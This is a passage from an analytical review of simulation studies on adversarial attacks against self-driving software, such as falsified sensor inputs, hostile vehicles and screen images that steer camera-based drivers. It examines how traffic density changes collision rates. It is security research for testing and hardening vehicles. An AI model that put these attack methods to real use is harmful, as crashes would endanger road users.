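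*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), a study of attacks through the messages that vehicles send each other, contains a similar case. One simulation that combined attacks had as many collisions as the simulation without an attack, although seven of its collisions were linked to the attack, so comparing only the totals can miss an attack's effects.

Autoware plans its route before departure and changes it only when it receives a new destination, so the attacker could not get it to enter a restricted area in either set of scenes. The zeros for DriveAllowed therefore can't be used to judge the effect of traffic.

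The z values also account for only one source of uncertainty, the random starting positions, which are unlikely to explain the changes in FollowCar and ReactLC. Song and colleagues used only 14 scenes, one for each mission in each condition. The FollowCar result comes from one highway with one set of additions, so the data don't show whether it would hold on another highway or with the extra car elsewhere.

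### What the victims hit

The number of collisions barely changed, from 122 to 128. Every recorded violation ended in a collision except in the StayLane mission, where openpilot left its lane without hitting anything 57 times in the sparse scenes and 34 times in the fuller ones. The share of violations that ended in a collision rose from 68% to 79% because there were fewer of these harmless lane departures and more FollowCar collisions. Once openpilot had left its lane, its chance of hitting something was about one in ten in both sets of scenes, so the higher share does not mean that traffic made each failure more dangerous.

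Across all 7,000 runs, Song and colleagues report that the victim hit a third-party vehicle in 57.8% of violations, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5%, and a fixed object such as a road sign in 7%. They also found that victims hit a wider variety of things in scenes with more road users. Some of this variety was inevitable, because a victim can only hit a cyclist in a scene that includes one. Surprisingly, victims seldom hit the added road users.

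Only two collisions in the fuller scenes are clearly of a new kind for their mission: one with a pedestrian or cyclist in ReactEV, and one with a vehicle in ReactMO. Another six, which are all the ReactSO collisions in the fuller scenes, are ambiguous. The paper's results table lists them as collisions with vehicles, but the published overall percentages match the counts only if these six are collisions with static objects. Counted that way, 197 of the 341 violations involve third-party vehicles (57.8%) and 24 involve static objects (7%). The obstacle may have been a stationary vehicle, as it is in one of the paper's examples, which could explain the discrepancy. If so, the victims were still hitting the obstacle that the mission had put in front of them.

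The FollowCar results contain another mismatch. The table lists all 118 collisions in that mission as collisions with vehicles, yet the paper describes a FollowCar attack in which the victim hits a highway barrier. The split between vehicles and objects is therefore less reliable than the total number of collisions.

Collisions with people fell from 17 to 12, a change well within chance. Nearly all of them occurred in ReactMO, which requires pedestrians or cyclists in any case. In the other six missions, the added pedestrian and cyclist were hardly ever in the victim's way, and 3,000 runs produced only one collision with either of them. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that bystanders raise the number of people hurt, but it is not strong evidence against it, because a single pedestrian may have been too far away. The paper illustrates the layout only for the intersection.

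These counts also do not show whether the collisions became more or less severe. ACERO records the victim's speed at the moment of the accident, but Song and colleagues do not compare those speeds between the two sets of scenes.

### Was it the traffic or the weather?

Song and colleagues think the total was lower because the other vehicles kept the attacker from carrying out some maneuvers within the constraints. This is plausible for ReactLC. In about 70% of the successful ReactLC attacks in the sparse scenes, the attacker's starting distance from the victim fell within the same 5-metre range. Attackers that started closer tended to crash into the victim, and those that started further away had no influence on it. A single extra car in that range could therefore keep the attacker from starting where it needed to.

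But the explanation is untested. ACERO checks every command it tries for broken constraints, so it could have counted how many it discarded in each set of scenes. If traffic had blocked the attacker, that number should have risen most in ReactLC, but the paper doesn't include it. Blocking also doesn't explain why FollowCar violations nearly doubled on the same type of road.

The weather is a serious alternative explanation, because it changed considerably along with the traffic. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, it rained in about 42% of the runs with extra road users, and the sun was less than 10 degrees above the horizon in one run in nine.

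The same study contains evidence that weather alone can stop an attack. Song and colleagues took one attack from each of the 28 distinct paths and replayed its commands in 14 preset weather conditions. On average, openpilot attacks worked in 36.8% of the conditions and Autoware attacks in 22.9%. ReactLC attacks succeeded least often, in only 2 of 56 replays, compared with 42 of 112 for FollowCar. ReactLC is also the mission in which violations fell most steeply in the scenes with extra road users.

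The comparison isn't exact, because a replay repeats fixed commands, while ACERO could search for new commands to suit the weather in the fuller scenes. It still shows that a fall in ReactLC violations would be unsurprising even without the added road users.

Bad weather can hinder the attacker in much the same way as traffic. Attacks succeeded in 21.4% of replays in rain and 29.1% without it. The researchers concluded from the driving logs that rain and sunset conditions disrupted the attacker's maneuvers, so that it crashed into other vehicles and broke its constraints. When they randomly altered each command by up to 5%, only about a quarter of attacks still worked. They do not report how often exact repeats succeed, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the changes caused.

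For FollowCar, the weather may have helped the attacker instead. Openpilot relied only on its camera, and one attack worked only on a wet, reflective road with the sun overhead. Reflections hid part of the road from the camera, and the attacker vehicle emerged from that part at close range. The sampled weather kept the road at least slightly wet in nearly every run. The wet roads could have caused some of the 38 additional violations, but the extra vehicle could also have caused them by taking up space the victim needed.

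The types of vehicle used in the attacks also changed. In the sparse scenes, the attacker drove a truck in 33 of the 40 successful FollowCar attacks and an SUV in only 3. In the fuller scenes, it drove a truck in 19 of 78 and an SUV in 46. ReactMO shifted similarly, from trucks in all 17 cases to sedans in 8 of 12. ACERO seems to have found different attacks in the fuller scenes, not just more or fewer of the same ones, although the number of distinct paths was 14 in both sets. Neither traffic nor weather obviously explains why SUVs became so much more effective.

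Even if the weather had stayed the same, the experiment could not have detected the rise and fall that the gap model predicts, because it compared only two levels of traffic. One vehicle, one pedestrian, one cyclist and a sign are far from dense traffic, and the paper does not report the number of vehicles per kilometre.

### No automatic emergency braking

The victims also lacked automatic emergency braking (AEB), a safety system in many real cars that uses radar and cameras to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes by itself. According to Song and colleagues, none of the available simulators supported AEB, and it might have prevented some of the collisions.

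AEB would probably have made the most difference in FollowCar, which concerns the car directly ahead, because the standard test procedure cited in the paper covers only forward collisions. If AEB had prevented many of the FollowCar collisions, the largest increase in the experiment would have shrunk or disappeared. AEB would be less dependable in ReactMO because such systems often miss pedestrians and cyclists and may work poorly at night. Sudden braking can also cause a collision with the car behind, which is another way surrounding traffic could determine who gets hurt. The experiment could not show this because neither set of scenes included AEB.

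### Why the software failed

Four of the researchers went through the driving logs to find out why each of the 28 attack paths worked. In 13 cases, something blocked the victim's view, and the victim detected an obstacle about a second before the crash or not at all. In 10 cases, the view was clear but the victim misclassified an object, lost track of it or predicted its path wrongly. The remaining 5, all in Autoware, were planning errors in which the victim had correct information about its surroundings but failed to find a safe path.

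| Software | Blocked view | Perception or prediction error | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Autoware | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Some of these faults would be easy to fix, since Song and colleagues trace three of the five planning errors to incorrect settings. In one case, a setting with a default value of zero prevented Autoware from planning to slow down for certain obstacles. When they raised the value and repeated the ReactSO attack, the victim avoided the crash. They suggest additional sensors for blocked views, since it is harder to obstruct a front camera and a side camera at once.

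The paper does not break down the causes by type of scene, so it is unclear whether the extra road users made any of them more common. One of its case studies shows that a third party can contribute to a failure even while stationary. The victim, an Autoware vehicle, approaches a police car stopped at a crossroads. The attacker vehicle begins a lane change in front of the victim, abandons it and drives around the police car. The victim then runs into the police car without braking. When the researchers removed the attacker vehicle, the victim stopped in time.

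Autoware had detected both vehicles correctly, but its prediction module mixed them up. The module predicted from the attacker's movements that the attacker would turn right. As the attacker passed the police car, the module applied this prediction to the police car instead. The victim therefore predicted that the road ahead would clear and did not brake.

The police car is both the object the victim hits and part of the cause of the crash, since the prediction module could not have mixed up two vehicles if there had been only one. This kind of fault may never appear in a test with a single attacker vehicle on an otherwise empty road. In the street scene, by contrast, the cyclist only takes away an escape route.

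Song and colleagues remark that some attacks worked only when certain road users were in the scene, but they do not say how many did. They mention this when discussing a possible extension in which several attackers, including pedestrians or cyclists, would work together. It would be useful to know whether a lone attacker's attack fails when a particular bystander is removed. Removing the attacker from the police-car scene showed that the attacker was necessary, and the same check would work for any third party.

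### Later studies

A short search found no replication of the comparison with the same software or newer versions. *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests the planning part of driving systems, cites the ACERO study. Celik and colleagues describe a more direct continuation, led by one of ACERO's authors. They connected openpilot to CARLA and surrounded it with cars controlled by CARLA's autopilot. However, they do not report violations for different amounts of traffic, and their published performance comparisons for their new search method use a grid puzzle, a mathematical function and a robot arm.

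The closest successor found is *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025), which studies chain reactions in a line of cars. It places an attacker at the front of a line of four vehicles in CARLA. The three behind the attacker use adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and following distance. The attacker tries to make two of them collide while staying out of the crash.

This set-up depends on surrounding traffic, which the researchers assume but do not simulate. They assume a highway so busy that nobody can change lanes, so the following cars can only brake or accelerate. This is an extreme case of traffic blocking escape routes. The researchers did not repeat the test with a free lane alongside, so their results do not show how many of the collisions depended on that assumption.

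They did vary the distance between the cars, which is related to density. With fixed attack patterns at 20 metres per second, most successful attacks occurred when the following cars tried to keep 5 to 7 metres apart. At 2 to 4 metres, the attack usually backfired, and with one of the two patterns the car behind hit the attacker in at least 96% of runs. When the program could freely choose the attacker's acceleration and braking, the cars were most vulnerable at 7 to 9 metres, and higher speeds allowed attacks to succeed at longer distances. Attacks were least successful at 11 metres or more.

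The attack's success therefore peaks at an intermediate distance between the cars. When they are very close together, the attacker cannot stay out of the crash, and when they are far apart, the cruise control has time to react. Success in the gap model peaks at an intermediate traffic flow for a related reason.

All of these distances are very short for highway traffic. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 5 to 7 metres in about a third of a second or less, and 11 metres in just over half a second. The two-second rule would require a gap of 40 metres. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues found a weakness in tightly packed queues, and they tested gaps of only up to 15 metres.

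## Simulations that change the amount of traffic

ACERO's fuller scenes had only four more road users than its sparse ones, and the weather also changed. To isolate the effect of traffic, researchers have to repeat an attack at several traffic levels and keep everything else the same. A handful of studies come close to this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, collisions rose sharply with traffic. In two others, traffic made little or no difference, and in another two, the attack was most effective at an intermediate level on at least some measures.

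Much of the conflict between the results arises because some attackers falsify data inside the victim's software and need no road space, while others have to hold a position among other cars.

### Falsifying the list of nearby vehicles

Traffic had its largest effect on an attack that involved no attacker vehicle. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) attacked driving policies trained by reinforcement learning to turn left across traffic at a junction without signals. Each policy receives the victim's speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only acceleration and braking, so the victim cannot steer around other vehicles.

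The attacker sees the policy's inputs and outputs but does not know its internal workings. It makes small changes to the data about the victim and the surrounding vehicles. A second learning program chooses when to make these changes and earns a reward only for collisions. On average, the attack needed two to four changes in a run of up to 30 steps.

Fan and colleagues controlled the amount of traffic by setting the probability that a vehicle arrives in any given second. They used 0.5 in their main experiments and added runs at 0.3 and 0.7. They call this probability traffic density, although an arrival rate is a flow. The table below averages their collision rates over four victims, each trained with a different algorithm, and over the two methods they used to compute the false data.

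| Attack | Arrival chance 0.3 | Arrival chance 0.5 | Arrival chance 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| Random false data at every step | 45% | 51% | 54% |
| Targeted false data at every step | 81% | 95% | 95% |
| Targeted false data at a few chosen steps | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Direct control of acceleration at a few chosen steps | 77% | 97% | 94% |

With targeted data at a few chosen steps, the collision rate was higher at 0.7 than at 0.3 for all four victims. FNI-RL, a policy designed for safe driving, had the largest increase, from 65% to 92%. The rates for the other three rose by 14 or 15 points. Each rate comes from 100 test runs, so chance alone would typically produce a change of about 5 points. Nearly all of the increase came between 0.3 and 0.5, after which the rate could not rise much further.

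Random false data had a less consistent effect. Collisions rose in six of the eight comparisons between 0.3 and 0.7 and fell by 1 and 3 points in the other two.

Without an attack, the victims crashed less often in heavier traffic. For example, the collision rate of the policy trained with the PPO algorithm fell from 32% to 6%. Under attack, the victims' average collision rate rose by 18 percentage points in heavier traffic. The difference between the attacked and unattacked averages therefore grew from 59 to 86 points. Looking only at the attacked runs would underestimate how much more damage the attack did in heavier traffic.

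It is unclear why the unattacked victims did worse in light traffic. If they trained only at the default setting of 0.5, they may have been poorly prepared for sparser traffic. Fan and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the victims or the attackers for each setting. Without retraining, part of the attack's weakness at 0.3 could come from the attacker's lack of training at that setting.

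### An attacker with nothing to hit

The results for direct control help explain the rise. Here the attacker replaces the victim's acceleration and does not have to deceive the policy. Even so, 23% of the runs in light traffic ended without a collision, probably because no other car was close enough to hit.

The attacker with direct control failed in 23%, 3% and 6% of runs when the chance of a vehicle arriving in each second was 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. Empty road alone could account for failures on this scale, since the chance that no vehicle arrives for four seconds is 24% (0.7⁴), 6% and less than 1% in the three cases. The four-second window is an arbitrary choice, so this rough match does not confirm the explanation.

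Because the simulations control the amount of traffic directly, there is also less need to explain the rise in collisions by saying that more nearby vehicles gave the attacker more data to falsify. Collisions rose just as much when the attacker falsified nothing.

In these simulations, the attacker is already inside the software, so its chance of getting into position is always 1, regardless of traffic. The amount of traffic changes how often a badly timed move encounters another car. It doesn't affect whether the victims can steer to escape, because they couldn't do so even on an empty road.

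How the attacked policy was trained also matters. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) compares CARRL, a driving policy trained to withstand falsified inputs, with other policies at different traffic densities. In the denser setting, most of the other policies failed almost completely under attack, while CARRL's success rate stayed close to 100% when the changes to its inputs were moderate. Dense traffic may therefore do the most harm to policies that are already easy to mislead.

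This kind of access would be hard for attackers to get on real roads. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes physical attacks as costly and sensitive to the environment, and attacks on the data itself as easier to carry out and better suited to systematic research. These experiments assume the attacker already has access, so they cannot show whether traffic would have prevented the attacker from getting it.

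### One hostile car among 50 others

Ruan and colleagues tested a maneuver attack using ScenePilot, their program that trains a hostile car to make a victim crash. The attack took place during a left turn across oncoming traffic in the CARLA simulator. They then added 30 or 50 background vehicles, driven by CARLA's traffic software, without changing the hostile car. The victims were three simple driving policies, each named after the algorithm that trained it.

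| Added vehicles | SAC | PPO | TD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| 30 | 99% | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| 50 | 99% | 85% | 88% | 91% |

Ruan and colleagues conclude that denser traffic made the scenes slightly harder by taking up space and changing the gaps and timing. A combined score for safety, driving function and etiquette, where lower means harder, also fell from 0.507 to 0.492. They attribute most of the pressure still to the hostile car, since the added vehicles drove normally.

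The increase in collisions is too small to show that traffic helped the attacker. If each figure came from 100 runs, it would typically vary by about 5 percentage points by chance. The results are better evidence that the attack still works in traffic. This is less surprising because ScenePilot's car is allowed to hit the victim, so it needs less open road than a car that had to avoid a collision.

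This test also could hardly have detected an increase, because the SAC policy crashed in 99% of runs before any vehicles were added. Elsewhere in the paper, Ruan and colleagues tried stronger driving systems on left-turn scenes that ScenePilot had generated against CARLA's Autopilot. Autopilot crashed in 11% of them, AIM-BEV in 15% and TransFuser in 16%. These crash rates could have risen much further, but the test with added vehicles did not include those systems.

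Counting close encounters might also have revealed a difference that the collision rate could not. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, two of the simulated attacks raised the number of encounters with a low time to collision from 794 without an attack to 861 and 859, or about 8% each.

The three policies also receive almost no information about the traffic around them. Their only inputs are the distance to the next point on the route, the victim's forward speed, how fast it is turning, and whether there is a vehicle in front. A car in the next lane can hit the victim or block the hostile car, but the victim cannot take it into account when choosing where to go. The test therefore provides little evidence about how traffic affects a system that looks for a free lane.

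The attack may not have caused all of the additional collisions, because the policies might have hit a few of the added background vehicles anyway. The collision rate counts any crash involving the victim, and the comparison has no runs with 30 or 50 background vehicles but without the hostile car. Fan and colleagues' unattacked runs show how much such a baseline can change with traffic.

### A screen that has to stay in view

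Some sensor attacks also require the attacker's car to hold a position near the victim. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JackZebra, an attack in which a car ahead of the victim shows images on a rear-mounted screen to bias the steering of a camera-based driving system. The attacker aims to lead the victim along a wrong route to a place of their choosing, while both cars appear to drive normally. The attacker's car keeps about 12 metres ahead and has to stay in the victim's view through one junction after another.

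Sun and colleagues tested the effect of traffic in CARLA using one randomly chosen wrong route and one victim, a driving model called SimLingo. SimLingo followed 100% of the wrong route in light, medium and heavy traffic.

The paper defines those levels inconsistently. The text gives 1, 2 and 4 vehicles per lane, but the table gives 2, 4 and 8. Both give 2, 6 and 12 vehicles per junction. The table also lists spacings of 25, 15 and 10 metres. If these are the gaps between 5-metre cars, the densities are about 33, 50 and 67 vehicles per kilometre. Over the short stretch that the cars occupy, even the light setting would then be denser than the fast road in the earlier comparison, which had 20 vehicles per kilometre.

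A test on a single route cannot show that traffic makes no difference. In the main experiment, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes, or 87%. If heavy traffic halved that rate, the attack would still have a more than 40% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen route.

Sun and colleagues attribute some failures in the main experiment to junctions where the timing of red lights and the behaviour of background vehicles kept the attacker from holding its position in front of the victim. Other failures came from simulator crashes and from roads too narrow for the two cars to line up. They do not say how many of the five failed routes for each victim had each cause.

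Sun and colleagues attribute the 100% result to having optimized the images to work against varied backgrounds, including different amounts of traffic. This could well help the images keep their effect when other cars are in view. It would not help if another car pulled into the 12-metre gap and hid the screen, or if the attacker got through a traffic light that stopped the victim.

The attack also failed more often on longer routes. Across the two victims Sun and colleagues tested, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and on 20 of 26 with three. They point out that on longer routes the attacker has to keep control over more decisions while the victim keeps trying to return to its own route. Traffic could also separate the two cars at each additional junction, but the results do not distinguish between these causes.

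### Spacing and congestion

Two other studies found an effect that peaks at an intermediate amount of traffic. In one, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues simulated a queue of vehicles using cruise control. An attacker that could choose its own acceleration and braking succeeded most often at following distances of 7 to 9 metres.

If the cars are 5 metres long, those distances correspond to 71 to 83 vehicles per kilometre. At 20 metres per second, the lowest speed in the tests, a lane that dense would carry between 5,100 and 6,000 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,800 at two-second headways. Real traffic at that density moves much more slowly, so the peak identifies a vulnerable cruise-control setting at a fixed speed and does not show what amount of highway traffic is most dangerous.

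Slowing the cars to a realistic speed could raise or lower the number of attacks. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues ran two search methods, each on queues that started from rest and on queues already moving at a steady speed. They found the most attacks at 30 metres per second, the highest speed they tried, in three of these four combinations, and at 20 metres per second in the fourth.

In the other study, *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy*, Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated tampering that makes some cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) brake briefly at random moments. The attack is meant to slow traffic without causing a crash. They modelled about 3 kilometres of a US interstate highway with four or five lanes, where the attack affected between 1% and 4% of all cars.

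Gunter and colleagues set three levels of congestion by changing how many vehicles entered the road, and they ran each level without an attack for comparison. Only the strongest of their three attacks did much in light and medium traffic. The level at which the attack did the most damage depends on how one measures it:

| Measure | Where the attack had most effect | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
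| Average speed | Medium congestion | Fell by more than 7% |
| Vehicles getting through | High congestion | Fell by up to 3% |
| Cost of lost time | High congestion | 434 dollars per kilometre and hour |

The attack cost at most 36 dollars per kilometre per hour in light traffic and 307 in medium traffic. Gunter and colleagues value an hour of a commuter's time at 14 dollars, so commuters lost about 3 hours per kilometre every hour in light traffic, 22 in medium traffic and 31 in high congestion. The cost is highest in high congestion because more people are delayed, even though the attack had a less clear effect on their average speed. Similarly, in the gap model, expected harm peaked at a higher traffic flow than the attacker's chance of success did.

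A braking car does little harm in light traffic because the disturbance soon dies out. In denser traffic, each driver behind has to slow down, and the disturbance can grow into a wave of braking that travels backwards along the road. Gunter and colleagues suggest that the effect on speed weakens in the densest traffic because such waves are already there, or possibly because fewer vehicles get through and the remaining traffic thins out and speeds up. They regard their results for dense traffic as uncertain and call for more simulations.

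Congestion also seems to make the attack harder to detect. Gunter and colleagues trained a detector on the speeds of cars in normal traffic and used it to look for tampered-with cars. Under the strongest attack, it flagged 11% of these cars in light traffic, 2.4% in medium traffic and none in high congestion. It also flagged 2% of the normal cars in light and medium traffic, so in medium traffic it was hardly better than guessing. Detection probably gets harder because cars in congestion already brake often, so a little extra braking does not stand out. Heavy traffic may therefore help attackers avoid detection, a benefit that collision rates do not measure.

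### Why the results differ

The five studies with figures for several traffic levels or spacings give the attacker and the victim very different abilities:

| Study | Does the attacker need a position near the victim? | Must the attacker avoid a crash of its own? | Can the victim steer away from danger? | Is there a comparison without an attack at each level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (2024) | No | There is no attacker vehicle | No | Yes |
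| Ruan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, but it cannot detect cars alongside | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, directly ahead | Yes | Yes, but there is nothing to escape from | No |
| Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues | Yes, directly ahead of the queue | Yes | No | No |
| Gunter and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A plausible explanation for the disagreement is that traffic leaves less room for attackers who need road space, which doesn't affect those who falsify data, and that more cars around the victim make its mistakes more likely to end in a collision. The quality of the evidence differs for each part of this explanation.

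It is largely an assumption that traffic does not hinder an attacker inside the software, because the simulation grants access to the data at every traffic level. Fan and colleagues measured what happens after that, and found that the same kind of interference causes more collisions when more cars are crossing the victim's path. This suggests that the additional cars leave less room for error. The runs with direct control support this inference, but the unattacked victims crashed less in heavier traffic, so more cars did not make every kind of driving more dangerous.

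The evidence that traffic takes road space away from attackers is weaker. Sun and colleagues report that it happened but not how often. In Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' tightest queues, the attacker was often hit from behind. This shows that an attacker needs room, but the car that hit it was one of its intended victims, not a third party. ACERO found fewer lane-change attacks in scenes with more traffic, but different weather could also have been the cause. Ruan and colleagues, whose attacker was free to hit the victim, saw no loss. None of these studies counts how many of the attacker's possible moves other vehicles blocked at each traffic level.

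There is even less evidence about blocked escape routes. In the studies by Fan and colleagues and by Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, the victim vehicles could only brake or accelerate. Those in Ruan and colleagues' study could steer but had no information about whether the next lane was free. No result here shows how often a capable driving system fails because traffic blocks its escape lane.

In the gap model, the attacker's chance of success first rises and then falls as traffic increases. The queue and highway studies also found peaks at intermediate traffic levels, but those peaks come from how cruise control reacts at different distances and how waves of braking spread. Fan and colleagues' results are closer to a special case of the model in which the attacker is always in position, so success depends only on whether another car is in the way. The chance of that rises with traffic and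 then levels off. Their collision rates of 75%, 93% and 93% have that shape, although their victims were turning across traffic rather than looking for a gap in the next lane.

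## Simulations that direct surrounding vehicles against the victim

Ordinary traffic blocks a victim's escape route only by chance, which is one reason the density studies reveal so little about how often it happens. Some scenario generators instead pick a few of the vehicles around the victim and steer them to where they should do the most harm. Their results give an idea of how much more dangerous an attack becomes when the attacker has accomplices, or when bystanders happen to be in the worst places.

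### How SCENGE turns traffic into accomplices

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues) describes SCENGE, a 2026 program that starts with a single attacker. A language model receives a short description of a harmless scene and adds one road user who endangers the victim, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. To keep the threat plausible, the model draws on 27 driving regulations, 100 questions from driving tests and 14 common types of crash.

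SCENGE then adds ten vehicles, lets CARLA's traffic software drive them normally and records their paths. It turns some of them into supporting vehicles in four steps:

1. It scores how strongly each vehicle's path relates to the paths of the victim and the attacker at each moment, giving recent moments more weight. The calculation resembles the attention mechanism in language models.
2. It adds up each vehicle's scores and selects the four vehicles with the highest totals.
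3. For each of the four, it finds the moment with the highest score and marks 60% of the path, centred on that moment, for adjustment.
4. It shifts the marked stretches little by little. The aims are to bring the vehicle close to the victim, keep its motion smooth and place it near the straight line between victim and attacker.

The closeness term is meant to take away the victim's room to maneuver, and the line term to block its view. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of the victim and 5 metres to the right. A van 10 metres ahead of the victim and 4 metres to the right is about 1.5 metres from the line between the victim and the pedestrian, so moving the van 1.5 metres to the left puts its centre on that line.

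Both terms only roughly measure whether a car is an obstacle. For example, a car directly behind the victim is close to it but does not block the next lane, and a car beyond the pedestrian can be exactly on the extended line without hiding her.

During the test, the victim reacts, but the four supporting vehicles follow their new paths exactly as scripted. They don't brake for the victim, and they can't adjust if it slows down and disrupts the timing.

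### What the supporting vehicles add

Liu and colleagues used SCENGE to generate 800 scenes and tested three driving policies in them, trained with the same algorithms (SAC, PPO and TD3) as the victims in ScenePilot's traffic test. On average, the policies crashed in 82.0% of scenes. They report this as 31.96% more severe collision cases than earlier generators produced, which is misleading in two ways. The figure is the difference in percentage points between SCENGE's collision rate and the 50.0% average of five other generators. The best of the five, ChatScene, reached 75.1%, only 6.9 points below SCENGE. The collision rate also counts every crash equally, however hard the impact, so it does not measure severity.

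This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supporting vehicles either, because the generators also differ in how they create the main threat. Liu and colleagues did vary the number of supporting vehicles, and the policies crashed in 80.3% of scenes with two, 82.0% with four and 78.1% with six. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 1 point if each figure comes from 2,400 runs (800 scenes with three policies), or about 2 points if it comes from only 800. The increase from two to four vehicles could therefore be chance, and six vehicles produced no more crashes than four. Liu and colleagues suspect that six vehicles get in each other's way and make the victim more cautious, but they did not test this.

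They do not report a collision rate with no supporting vehicles. Their only comparison with and without them uses a different victim, LMDrive, which combines a language model with cameras and LiDAR. Higher values are better for the victim in every column:

| Scene | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim alone | 92.2% | 0.97 | 87.7 ± 2.4 |
| One attacker | 92.9% | 0.90 | 83.7 ± 4.7 |
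| One attacker with supporting vehicles | 89.9% | 0.89 | 80.4 ± 5.5 |

The supporting vehicles lowered the driving score by 3.3 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either figure. The driving score is roughly the product of route completion and the infraction score. The infraction score hardly changed, so most of the drop came from LMDrive completing less of its route. The supporting vehicles may have held LMDrive up more than they made it break rules or crash.

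Even this small effect might not come from coordination, because the setup in the last row both adds vehicles and steers them against the victim. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues would have needed a run in which the same vehicles drove normally.

They also recreated two of the threats with a real automated vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each. In 11 runs of the first test, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from a hidden spot, and in 9 runs of the second, it failed to change course for an accelerating scooter during a left turn. These failures show that the threats can also occur outside the simulator. But they did not repeat the pedestrian test with a clear view, so it is unknown how many of the 11 failures the obstruction caused.

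### From one attacker to five

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the number of attackers more directly, by turning one to five vehicles in recorded Waymo traffic scenes into attackers.

A language model writes a short program that ranks the vehicles in a scene by how useful they would be as attackers. A simulator measures how often the chosen vehicles hit the victim, and the language model uses the result to revise the program. Each attacker then follows whichever of its plausible paths is most likely to lead to a collision. The calculation treats the attackers as independent, so each one tries to hit the victim itself and is not rewarded for blocking the victim's escape to help another attacker.

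The table shows how often the victim crashed. The replayed victim repeats its recorded journey and cannot react, while the reacting victim is a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Attackers | Replayed victim, chosen attackers | Reacting victim, chosen attackers | Reacting victim, random attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 45.0% | 22.1% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
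| 4 | 92.9% | 54.8% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 54.8% | 36.9% |

A second attacker raised the rate by 27 points against the replayed victim but by only 6 against the reacting one. Apparently, a victim that can avoid the best-placed vehicle can usually avoid the next one too. The rate for chosen attackers stopped rising after the third, perhaps because the remaining vehicles were too far away to affect the victim.

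The choice of attacking vehicle mattered more than the number of attackers. One well-chosen attacker caused a crash in 45.0% of scenes, compared with 36.9% for five attackers picked at random.

The table has no row for zero attackers, but a second experiment does include that case. Mei and colleagues trained victims on different sets of scenes and tested each victim on 100 new ones with no attacker, one attacker and two:

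| Victim's training scenes | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 22.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Also scenes with two attackers, chosen by a fixed formula | 19.5% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Also scenes with one attacker, chosen by the language model's program | 13.3% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| Also scenes with two attackers, chosen by the language model's program | 8.8% | 18.0% | 23.8% |

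The first attacker raised the crash rate by 9 to 18 points and the second by another 5 to 7. The values for the victim trained only on recorded traffic varied by several points between training runs, but the second attacker had less effect than the first on all four victims.

This experiment also shows why crash counts overstate what attackers achieve. The first victim crashed in 22.6% of ordinary scenes, so more than half of its crashes with one attacker could have happened without any attack. These victims drive much worse than any system on public roads, and a second attacker might affect a better driver differently.

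### One attacker and two supporters

In LLM-attacker, any of the attackers may hit the victim. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assigns separate roles. One vehicle, the primary attacker, causes the collision. Up to two supporting vehicles may block the victim's way out or press it from behind, but the program rejects any scene in which they touch it.

A language model trained on 1,500 examples chooses the type of collision, the primary attacker and the supporters. The program then selects a path that will likely take the attacker into the victim at the intended place and time. It also selects paths for the supporters that put pressure on the victim without contact and do not overlap with the attacker's path.

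The separation makes the cause of a crash easier to identify. With the full program, Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 92.6% of scenes, and no scene had collisions with more than one vehicle. When they removed the language model that assigns the roles but allowed the same number of vehicles, attacks succeeded in 93.0% of scenes, but 43.6% of scenes had collisions with more than one vehicle.

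However, the 92.6% provides almost no evidence of how much supporters help, because the victim in that test followed a fixed path and never tried to escape. Supporters are not allowed to touch the victim, so they could not change its path, and the result depends almost entirely on the primary attacker.

Tests with reacting victims are more informative. Against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, KG-ASG succeeded in 39.0% of scenes, compared with 30.3% for CAT, an earlier generator of the kind that KG-ASG builds on. But Wang and colleagues took the CAT figure from earlier work and caution against treating such comparisons as strict rankings. They report no results for KG-ASG without supporters, so it is again unknown how much blocking escape routes contributes.

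The researchers also tested three controllers that can brake or otherwise respond to the attack. On the first attempt, attacks succeeded in 39.0% to 47.4% of scenes. When an attack failed, KG-ASG examined how the victim had escaped and tried again, up to five times. If the victim had braked early, the attacker acted later and left it less room to brake. If the victim had steered away, the program strengthened the blocking at its side. Success rates rose by 7 to 14 points, to between 51.8% and 55.4%, and these gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

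A real attacker can't repeat the same encounter, so the first attempts are a better guide to what one driver could do. The retries do show that precise timing matters, which would also make an attack harder among bystanders whose movements the attacker can't predict.

### Limits on steering and acceleration

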